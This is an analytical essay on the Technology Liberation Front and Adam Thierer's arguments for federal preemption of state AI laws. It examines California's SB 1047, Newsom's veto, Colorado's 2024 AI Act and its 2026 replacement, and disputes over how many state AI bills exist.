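# The Technology Liberation Front on state AI bills, California's SB 1047 and federal preemption

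## What is the Technology Liberation Front's case against state AI laws?

The Technology Liberation Front (TLF) is a libertarian group blog about technology policy in the United States, with the tagline "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". It began on 14 August 2004. *TLF Turns 7* (2011), an anniversary post, gives the founding aim as bringing together analysts who worried about "rising calls for government control of the Internet", and counts more than 5,800 posts by that date. The blog's main subjects in those years and the following decade included copyright, net neutrality, online advertising and Bitcoin.

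Adam Thierer writes most of the blog's AI coverage. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He previously worked at the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, was president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, and worked at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to a career note on his "running list", the TLF page that indexes his AI writing. He was a main contributor well before the blog began covering AI, and wrote or co-wrote eight of the fifteen most-read posts listed in *15 Years of the Tech Liberation Front* (2019).

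American states can legislate on most matters unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents them. Congress has passed no general law on AI, and many state legislatures have begun to write their own. Thierer argues that Congress should stop most of this state legislation.

The argument uses four terms. Preemption occurs when federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme, displaces state law. A patchwork is a set of differing state rules that one company must obey. Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear. Its opposite, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it. In an April 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer wrote that precaution treats innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and said the default should be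 "innovation allowed".

Permissionless innovation still leaves room for law. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and that targeted laws should handle particular abuses. His case involves two separate questions: who makes the rules (preemption or a patchwork) and how strict they are (permissionless innovation or precaution). A state can be permissive and Congress can be precautionary, and several steps in his case look different once the two questions are separated.

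### The January 2024 post

The main text is the Technology Liberation Front's *We Need Federal Preemption of State & Local AI Regulation*, which Thierer posted on 22 January 2024. In six short paragraphs and a reading list, it summarises *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*, an opinion column he had published the day before in The Hill, a Washington newspaper. The post is blunter about preemption than the column, which has the examples.

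Thierer first argues that AI is "inherently national (and even global) commerce and speech". Companies usually offer a chatbot or hiring tool in every state, so a rule in one state can change the product for everyone. Thierer later added an economic argument in written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. AI systems have economies of scale and network effects, meaning that they work better as more people use them, so state rules that obstruct data sharing or make systems less compatible impose costs beyond the state's borders.

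That is a fair argument that state AI rules affect people in other states, but a weaker one that states should not make them. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm lives in a particular state, and states have long regulated employment, insurance and lending by firms that operate nationwide. The point about speech does even less to favour Congress over the states, because the First Amendment binds both. Thierer returned to speech in a later Hill column, which the R Street Institute also carries as *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025). He presents a choice between freedom to innovate and speak and "European-style regulatory repression of commerce and content", but a federal law could repress content just as well as a state law.

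The post's next premise is that state rules together amount to "death-by-a-thousand-cuts", even if no single rule is ruinous, as paperwork grows and innovation and investment shrink. The Hill column illustrates this with examples from two large states.

New York supplies most of the material:

- Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed "Empire AI", a $400 million university consortium to build a computing centre. Thierer doubts that such industrial policy works but grants that it at least promotes AI.
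- Three state lawmakers had proposed a "robot tax act", with tax penalties for employers whose software displaced workers.
- New York City had adopted a rule in 2021 that requires fairness audits of digital hiring tools.

The column cites California's 2023 proposals to regulate AI in hiring, and a newer bill there that would have required the state's Department of Technology to "establish safety, privacy, and nondiscrimination standards" for AI services.

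In January 2024, the premise of a patchwork was mostly a forecast. Only the New York City audit rule was already law. The others were proposals, and Empire AI was a subsidy. The column also mentions a plan by Bill de Blasio, the city's former mayor, for an agency to oversee workplace automation, but he proposed it as a presidential candidate in 2019, and the agency would have been federal. Thierer calls the states' ideas "contradictory", but his contrast is with a state that both spends on AI and restricts it, and a company can operate under both policies. None of the examples is a pair of rules that a company could not obey together. The closest to a strict patchwork is the prospect of separate hiring rules in New York City and California, and the column includes no estimate of what complying with both would cost.

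Critics doubt the forecast too. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all coped with local regulation. Thierer's testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* draws the opposite lesson from some of the same industries, listing aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as fields in which Congress overrode state rules that got in the way of commerce. Neither is wrong about food and drugs, where federal law displaces state rules on some questions and leaves others alone. The comparison supports preempting particular rules where they clash, which is much less than the Technology Liberation Front post asks for.

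Thierer's second complaint in the column, after the patchwork, is that the California bills would let state officials "dictate AI policy for innovators across the nation". The fear is that one big state would set the rule for everybody, since a company may find it cheaper to build a single product to California's standard than to build two. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, and Thierer make this their central argument in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. They write that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York think their worries about AI entitle them "to impose their will on the rest of the country". In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) name Thierer among those who warn of a patchwork dominated by big Democratic states.

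Both harms are possible, but each makes the other less likely. If every company builds to California's rule, there is in practice one national rule, and the objection is that Californians chose it and that it is too strict. If companies face many incompatible rules, no state is dominant. Evidence for one harm is therefore not evidence for the other, but Thierer tends to switch between them without saying so.

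### The internet precedent

Thierer's model is American internet policy in the 1990s. In the post, he calls for the same "principled, pro-innovation federal framework" that the country adopted for the internet "a generation ago", which the Hill column credits to both Congress and the Clinton administration. In his testimony to the House hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), two months after the post, the central document is the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton White House issued in July 1997. On his reading, it made freedom to innovate the default. Digital technologies were "born free", and the government dealt with problems through negotiation among the interested parties and through flexible rules, without requiring firms to seek approval first. Europe chose heavier regulation. As evidence of the result, Thierer notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest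 digital companies are American and that it is hard to name a European one.

The count cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because the United States also had deeper venture capital, a huge market in one language and a head start in computing. The comparison with Europe also doesn't support the case against patchworks. In a February 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer's example of European excess is the General Data Protection Regulation, the 2018 privacy law that applies across the whole European Union. If that law held European firms back, the cause was a strict common rule, not a patchwork.

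The 1997 framework was a statement of executive-branch policy and could not displace state law. Statutes could, and the *AI at a Crossroads* testimony names two, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Each overrode state law on specific subjects. Section 230 of the 1996 act shields websites from most liability, under both state and federal law, for what their users post. The 1998 act stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress never overrode state internet law in general. California passed a data-breach notification law in 2002 and a broad privacy act in 2018, and the American industry led the world throughout. The precedent is good evidence that a light federal approach and some targeted preemption can go with rapid growth, but it offers little evidence of what would have happened if Congress had overridden most state rules.

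### What Congress should do, and probably won't

Thierer concludes from these premises that Congress should enact "some sort of preemption of most of the state and local constraints" on AI. The Hill column more mildly proposes national guidelines that limit the scope of state and local regulation. The March 2024 testimony includes preemption in a four-part programme: flexible standards matched to risk, reliance on existing agencies sector by sector, preemption of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a green light for entrepreneurs. The footnote to the preemption item cites only the Hill column. None of the three texts explains which state laws would escape preemption.

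The last premise is that Congress is unlikely to preempt state AI laws. Thierer could not find "a single AI bill in front of Congress" that would preempt most state and local activity. In October 2023, he had already predicted on the blog that Congress would pass no AI legislation that session, because the subject was too broad, too many interests wanted something from it, and extreme proposals dominated the discussion. If Congress did act, he added, it would probably create new mandates and agencies and leave the state ones in place, "piling bad mandates on top of bad mandates". Meanwhile, competition from China was growing. He therefore ends the column by saying that state lawmakers will have to adopt better policies themselves, though he would prefer Congress to lead.

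Uniformity matters to Thierer, but light regulation matters more, and preemption appeals to him mainly as a way to get it. He rejects a strict federal law that leaves state laws in place, but he does not consider a strict one that overrides them. Such a law would end the patchwork and give companies one set of rules, yet what he writes about Europe suggests that he would oppose it. His concern about competition with China points the same way, since a burden slows American firms equally whether Washington or Sacramento imposes it. A reader who thinks AI needs firm rules can accept his whole account of the patchwork and still want Congress to set a high national standard.

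### Is AI already regulated?

A light federal framework is easier to defend if other law already deals with the harms, as Thierer had argued seven months earlier in *Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?* (22 June 2023). Thierer noted that the federal government has 2.1 million employees and 434 departments, many of which were already working on AI. In February 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had required Tesla to recall its self-driving software and update more than 300,000 vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration, which can also order recalls, had for years reviewed medical devices that use machine learning. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued a memo on how employment discrimination law covers algorithms, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued a similar statement about lending. Courts were beginning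 to apply the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Thierer wanted policymakers to see how well these agencies and courts handled AI before adding more regulation.

The post is about proposals for new federal regulators and does not discuss the states. Its argument applies to state AI laws only by extension, in that new state laws are redundant if existing law suffices. But the common law of negligence and defective products is mostly state law, which state courts apply, so a preemption statute that reached it would remove some of the protection Thierer relies on.

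Some of his examples have also held up better than others. *One Year Later*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, reports that the Trump administration has "removed agency guidance on algorithmic discrimination". The employment memo and the lending statement were guidance of that kind. People can still sue under the civil rights statutes behind them, which remain in force, but employers and lenders have less official explanation of how those statutes apply to software. The recall powers are more secure because they rest on acts of Congress, which an administration cannot withdraw by itself. So by 2026 the claim that AI is already governed holds up better for cars and medical devices than for hiring and credit, and most of the state rules criticized in the Hill column concern hiring.

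In his March 2024 testimony, Thierer warned that a president's executive order "can be changed with the stroke of a pen by a different president", and concluded that Congress should legislate. Agency guidance is no more durable. His views on the agencies are also in some tension. In the 2023 post he counts the Federal Trade Commission's interest in AI as proof that oversight exists, but in the testimony he objects to President Biden's order for pushing the same commission to police AI more aggressively. He can consistently hold that the commission has enough power and should use it sparingly, but the less agencies use their powers, the weaker the argument that their existence makes state laws unnecessary.

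### What appeared on the blog

The blog itself published little of this. Its 2024 archive contains three posts, all by Thierer: the January post on preemption, a September notice of a panel video, and the Technology Liberation Front's *Event video* (2024), a 19 December notice about a Federalist Society discussion of AI policy under President Trump. Thierer's feed on the blog had nothing newer in April 2026, and the January 2024 post was still the latest under the blog's "regulation" tag in June 2026. Other contributors can post under other tags, so these listings do not rule out a TLF post on the 2025 moratorium, a proposal in Congress to ban states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period.

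Links on the subject were added to the running list until its last update, on 3 April 2025. Six of its entries are from the blog itself, the newest being the "Wild West" post, and the January 2024 argument is listed under The Hill. Everything later appeared elsewhere. R Street published *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), and Thierer attacked the "blue states" in his Substack newsletter. His commentaries on the two state measures he fought hardest in 2024 also appeared outside the blog. R Street published the one on the Colorado AI Act in May, and he posted the essay on California's SB 1047 on Medium, a self-publishing site, in August.

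## What were the objections to California's SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act?

California's SB 1047 concerned catastrophes that a very powerful AI model might cause, while the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, concerned unfair decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Thierer's main objection to SB 1047 was that law should address what AI systems do rather than how capable they are. This objection is harder to make against the Colorado act, which applied to systems according to their use.

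Besides the May essay on Colorado and the August essay on SB 1047, Thierer's running list includes R Street essays of 2 May and 30 September, a column in The Hill of 28 September, and coalition letters of 18 June and 27 August. The dates matter for SB 1047 because the legislature heavily amended the bill in mid-August.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, and both houses had passed it by 29 August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change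 the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
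- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow it, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown requirement applied to training and to copies under the developer's control, but not to copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care over safeguards,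 and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Civil penalties required a violation that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, for which the bill did not require harm.

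Employees could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was breaking the rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection also covered contractors, and warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Companies that ran very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

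### Objections to the earlier drafts

Some of the best-known objections were to provisions that the final version of SB 1047 did not contain. The R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* quotes Thierer's warning that a new Frontier Model Division would have "sweeping powers to regulate advanced AI systems". In June he and nine others attacked the division's fees, the threat of criminal liability and a "limited duty exemption" in a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). The exemption offered lighter duties to developers who could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance, but the signatories read it as a demand that developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models.

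The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed dropping the exemption, and the amendments of 15 August addressed most of the other objections. Tech Policy Press lists the main amendments, and *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by supporters of the bill, describes the new publication rule.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
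| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board to approve rules; attorney general enforces |
| False statements | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties |
| Penalties on developers before any harm | Available | Only for an imminent threat |
| Safety protocol | Full copy to the division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the attorney general on request |

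The criminal penalty in the earlier drafts was for perjury, which is much narrower than the critics' suggestion that a developer could become a criminal if a stranger misused its model. Some critics also repeated objections to the old text after it had changed. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, saying the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", three weeks after its standard had been changed to reasonable care.

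Other objections survived. The June letter pointed out that the cost of a training run is hard to state. The letter of 27 August, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), added that large customers negotiate their own cloud prices, so an "average market price" may not exist. The June letter also noted that computing gets cheaper, so a rival could train an equally powerful model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the law. That is a real flaw in the threshold, but the obvious fix is to drop the cost test, which would bring more companies under the law.

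Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change, had a stronger complaint. The bill did not require them to shut down copies outside their control, but it did require them to consider before release what people might do with modified versions, including versions without the original safeguards. A company can watch for misuse of a model it keeps on its own servers and respond, but it cannot take back a model it has published, so reasonable care could in practice mean not publishing. Supporters could answer that the decision to publish needs care because it cannot be undone. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments in a letter of 19 August but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

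### Should law regulate capability or use?

Thierer's central objection, which did not depend on the draft of SB 1047, was that regulation "should not bottle up underlying system capabilities" but should deal with "real-world outputs and system performance". He wrote this in the R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* the day after the veto. He had already called it "the most important principle for AI regulation" in the title of a June 2023 essay for R Street. R Street and seven other groups made the same point in the August letter. They accepted that the amendments were in good faith but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse".

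The argument is that a general-purpose model has many uses, most of them harmless, and its developer cannot foresee or control them all. Regulating a particular application would therefore avoid the burden that regulating the model would place on every other use. Thierer again relies on existing agencies and the courts, and wants government to address risks it can prove in particular applications.

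This works well for harms that are limited and reversible, such as a faulty loan decision, but less well for the harms in SB 1047. A person who uses a model to build a biological weapon cannot compensate the victims, and punishment comes too late for them. The agencies that Thierer cites only partly support his argument. Each covers a single industry, so they are narrower than SB 1047, but the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration require evidence that a drug or an airliner is safe before it goes into service. They therefore do not support a general rule against acting before harm occurs.

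The August letter called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT posed no existential threat. But the bill's findings were about what "future development" might make possible, which research on 2024 chatbots could not settle.

Supporters replied that critics had exaggerated what the bill required. It applied only to the largest developers, who had to publish a safety plan and follow it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says that developers would write the details of their own protocols, and that negligence law already requires them to take reasonable care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, called it "centrally a transparency bill". According to a sponsors' press release in *SB 1047 Was Vetoed, But Public Commentary Now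 Can Assist*, the bill's backers included more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and over 70 academics, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after changes.

The supporters are right about the number of companies and the freedom to write one's own plan, but the word "transparency" leaves out the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The point about negligence law weakens Thierer's case more, because he relies on lawsuits as part of the alternative to SB 1047 and so can't easily treat a duty of reasonable care as ruinous. He has a stronger case against the audits, the reports and the checks on cloud customers, which negligence law does not require.

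He also objected that the bill was "extraterritorial". Its definition of a developer had no geographical limit, so California could have regulated AI companies anywhere in the country that did business there. SB 1047 illustrates the fear of one dominant state much better than the hiring bills in his January column, because a company cannot sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for Texas. However, under a clause near the end, the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

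### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Thierer, who welcomed the veto as a victory for "policy pragmatism", partly shared Newsom's view. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a "high-risk" setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

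But Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered too little. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he thought it might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. A legislature that took this objection seriously would regulate more models than SB 1047 did. Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

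Newsom's message and Thierer's essay differ most on the role of the states. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", "especially absent federal action by Congress". Thierer's essay leaves this out and predicts that the debate will move to Washington. The essay also presents Newsom as saying that AI policy must be "led by experts" and rooted in science, but in the message those words describe risk studies that were already under way.

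The veto was a limited victory for the bill's opponents. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, by a critic of the bill, praises the veto but points out that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills from the same session and intended to regulate further. Legal Dive reported Wiener's complaint that developers of powerful AI now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

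### What the Colorado AI Act required

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring high-risk settings and critical decisions. Four months earlier, Colorado had passed a law on both. Regardless of model size, the Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or substantially help to make, a "consequential decision" about a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, education or health care.

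The Colorado act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It applied "regardless of intent", according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025) reports that developers, who build the systems, had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Developers also had to disclose information about their systems. Deployers, who use the systems to make decisions, had the same duty of care. According to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, deployers also had to adopt a risk-management policy, carry out an annual review for discrimination, notify the people affected and give them a way to appeal. They also had to complete impact assessments,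 which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and likely effects.

Suppose a Denver company receives 1,000 applications for a job, 600 from men and 400 from women. It buys software that ranks the applicants and interviews the top 100, 72 men and 28 women, so 12% of the men and 7% of the women get interviews. Under the 2024 act, the software vendor, as the developer, should have looked for this kind of risk before selling the product and warned the employer about it. The employer, as the deployer, should have assessed the software before using it, told applicants about it, offered rejected ones an appeal, and checked the results each year. Because the gap could reflect real differences in relevant experience rather than discrimination, the employer would have had to investigate the cause.

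This is also the core of the civil-rights case. A woman whom the software ranks low sees only her own rejection, not the other 999 results, and may not know that software was involved. She therefore has little chance of using the discrimination laws that already protect her. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), describes the act as protecting access to jobs, health care, education, housing and "other life necessities". The president of Colorado's senate, James Coleman, gave a personal example in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A job application under the name Rashad got no reply, but a second one two weeks later, under the name James, succeeded. Coleman argued that technology should not repeat what people already do, though he did not claim that software was to blame in this case.

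### Polis's reservations and Thierer's essay

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry and others to help "fine tune the provisions" before the act took effect, which was then scheduled for 1 February 2026. In his letter to legislators, he objected to the "complex compliance regime" and to a test that ignored intent. He also called for a "cohesive federal approach" that would limit and preempt the differing burdens imposed by states.

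Thierer's 20 May essay for the R Street Institute, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, centred on this letter, which he thought read more like a veto. He argued that existing discrimination law should come first, that impact assessments would burden start-ups and open-source developers most, and that officials would go on a "bureaucratic fishing expedition" for bias. He expected other states to copy the act and urged Congress to step in. The letter gave his case unusually strong support, since a Democratic governor was asking Washington to override laws like the one he was signing. But Polis did sign the act, and wrote that its guardrails and long lead time were "adequate" for him to do so.

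Polis complained that the act regulated the *results* of using AI, regardless of intent. In his essay, Thierer called this astute, but he also wrote that regulators should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes". These positions conflict, because a test that looks at results and ignores intent is a test of outcomes. Thierer's principle gives him a good argument against compulsory assessments before anyone has found a problem, but none against the part of the act that Polis disliked most. That part is also less novel than Polis suggested, at least in hiring, where federal law has applied since 1971 to practices that disadvantage a protected group, even without intent to discriminate.

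The argument about cost is more persuasive, though the essay has no figures. Many employers buy their hiring software and know little about how it works, so they would have to go back to the vendor or to a consultant for an annual assessment. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how often the assessments would catch discrimination that would otherwise go unnoticed, and neither side had evidence on that in 2024.

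### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

In 2025 Colorado's legislature failed to agree on a rewrite of the Colorado AI Act and postponed it to 30 June 2026. An analysis from the University of Denver attributes the delay to pressure from the technology industry and its lobbyists and to the practical costs of implementation. In April 2026 xAI, which had supported SB 1047, sued in federal court to block the Colorado act. The vendor Enterprise DNA reports that the US Justice Department later joined the case.

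Colorado's attorney general agreed with xAI not to enforce the act for now, and the judge turned the agreement into an order, but the court has not struck the act down. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the order bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues. The order also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session.

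Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, within weeks, on 14 May 2026, after large majorities in both houses had approved it. It repeals the 2024 act, which never took effect, and starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies on notices and individual rights. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible.

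In the Denver example, the vendor would now give the employer documentation on the software's training data, limitations and proper use. The employer would tell applicants that it uses the software and explain the software's part in any rejection within 30 days. A rejected woman could correct a wrong employment date, but could not demand a change to the score itself. She could also ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the result, if such a review is commercially reasonable. Nobody would have to compare the 12% with the 7%, so she would have to discover the pattern some other way. She could still sue under the state's discrimination laws, and a court would divide liability between vendor and employer according to fault.

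PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from the technology towards its real-world outcomes, which sounds like Thierer's principle. That is only half right, because the 2024 act already regulated companies according to how they used a system and made them look for discriminatory outcomes across a whole group. The new law instead mostly regulates the procedure around each decision.

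Thierer took Colorado's difficulties as confirmation of his objections. *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, his article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presented the act as a rushed attempt that left lawmakers "scrambling to fix their own mistakes". By 2026 the act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, partly agreed, telling CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". The lawmakers' retreat is good evidence that the compliance burden worried people who supported the act's aims, but it doesn't show what the act would have cost or prevented. The state also made the correction itself, without preemption.

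The dispute continues under the new law. In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the repealed act, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In October, business groups told the attorney general that his draft rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. Also that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's case was still open and enforcement was still on hold.

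## Do hundreds of state AI bills add up to a regulatory patchwork?

SB 1047 never became law, and Colorado replaced its AI act before the act took effect, so neither measure shows that companies already face a patchwork. Thierer and his co-authors rely mainly on the number of AI bills in state legislatures to show that they do. Most of these bills never pass, and most of the ones that pass put no duties on AI companies. The laws that do bind companies differ sharply on some subjects, such as therapy chatbots, and very little on others, such as frontier models.

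### Where the counts come from

Bill counts entered the argument in January 2024, when Thierer's column in The Hill quoted a trade association's figure of a 440% rise in state AI bills in the year to September 2023. Later pieces gave totals:

- In October 2024, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute reported 762 measures pending in 45 states and 80 passed, citing "one legislative tracking system". The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project ran the piece on its blog on 9 October, and it is also available as the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*.
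- In March 2025, Thierer wrote in The Hill that "nearly 900" measures were moving, more than in all of 2024. The R Street Institute copy credits "one AI bill tracking service".
- On 9 May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported on the legal site Lawfare that the year's total had reached 1,000, or almost eight new bills a day. They name no tracker, and their total includes some federal bills.
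- In March 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, by Thierer and Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, gave a figure of "more than 1,500 bills", again without naming a tracker.

None of these counts appeared on the Technology Liberation Front itself. In his January 2024 post there, Thierer complains of accumulating mandates without counting them, and his other posts on the site between June 2023 and December 2024 don't count state bills either. His running list links to the October 2024 and March 2025 pieces, but he last updated it a month before the Lawfare article appeared.

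The figures are hard to check because the trackers are missing. Thierer's May 2025 testimony for the hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* does have a footnote for its "over 1,000" bills, but it cites an essay from 13 February, which cannot have counted bills introduced between then and May.

Other counts show how much the total depends on the definition of an AI bill. On 20 March 2026, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* reported just over 800 bills for that year's session, in 44 states and the District of Columbia. It used the tracker of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of the legislatures. The foundation also wants a federal framework to replace state laws, so it had no reason to understate the total.

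Thierer and Kolas's figure is nearly twice as high. They count bills with an AI "nexus", which could include a budget or privacy bill that mentions AI only in passing. Bills carried over from 2025 may also explain part of the gap, because many states have two-year sessions. But the lower figure seems to include some of those too, because several of the foundation's examples, from New York, South Carolina and Vermont, have 2025 bill numbers. Thierer and Kolas don't name their tracker, so readers can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

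Of the 800 bills, 188 concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Many deepfake bills punish the person who makes or shares the fake but impose no requirements on the company that built the software. Only 14 of the 800 had passed by 20 March, including a Vermont rule on labelling AI videos of political candidates and a New York ban on using AI to displace government workers.

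The 1,000 bills in the Lawfare article include some that Frazier and Thierer like. They praise bills to study the government's use of AI, bills to promote that use, and "right to compute" measures in Montana and New Hampshire that would protect access to computing. They object to "most" of the rest, but don't say how many that is. One of their main examples of the danger is a group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. They can reasonably object to what that law would require, but a uniform law is an odd example of a patchwork.

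### How many bills became law?

Hayden (2026) gives the most detailed answer in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Hayden starts with data from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, 136 (12%) became law, and 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

Other trackers give different results for the same year. In their rebuttal of Thierer for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab that includes almost anything related to AI. They also cited a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which lists only bills that apply to private organisations and cover more than one sector. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which argues for preemption,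 cites an NCSL figure from July.

| Tracker | AI bills in 2025 | Became law | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | Hayden |
| Vanderbilt, to 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | Winters and Weiland |
| NCSL | Over 1,000 | About 100 by July | Free State Foundation, Reason |
| IAPP, to July | 56 | 6 | Winters and Weiland |

Depending on the definition, then, the states had passed six AI laws by the summer of 2025 or more than two hundred.

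Hayden also reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, drawn mostly from NCSL and MultiState. He included budgets that fund AI research and left out laws on self-driving vehicles. The two largest groups were government use of AI and advisory committees, with 85 laws, and deepfakes, with 82. Education had 46 and budgets had 43, and a law could fall into more than one group. Only 33 of the 276 laws, again 12%, placed specific duties on developers or deployers, and they came from 12 states.

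That is strong evidence against counting each of a thousand bills as a burden, although the figure of 33 may be low. Hayden does not list the 33 laws, and his survey mentions at least seven states that bar health insurers from refusing care solely on an AI system's recommendation. An insurer would probably consider such a ban a duty on a deployer.

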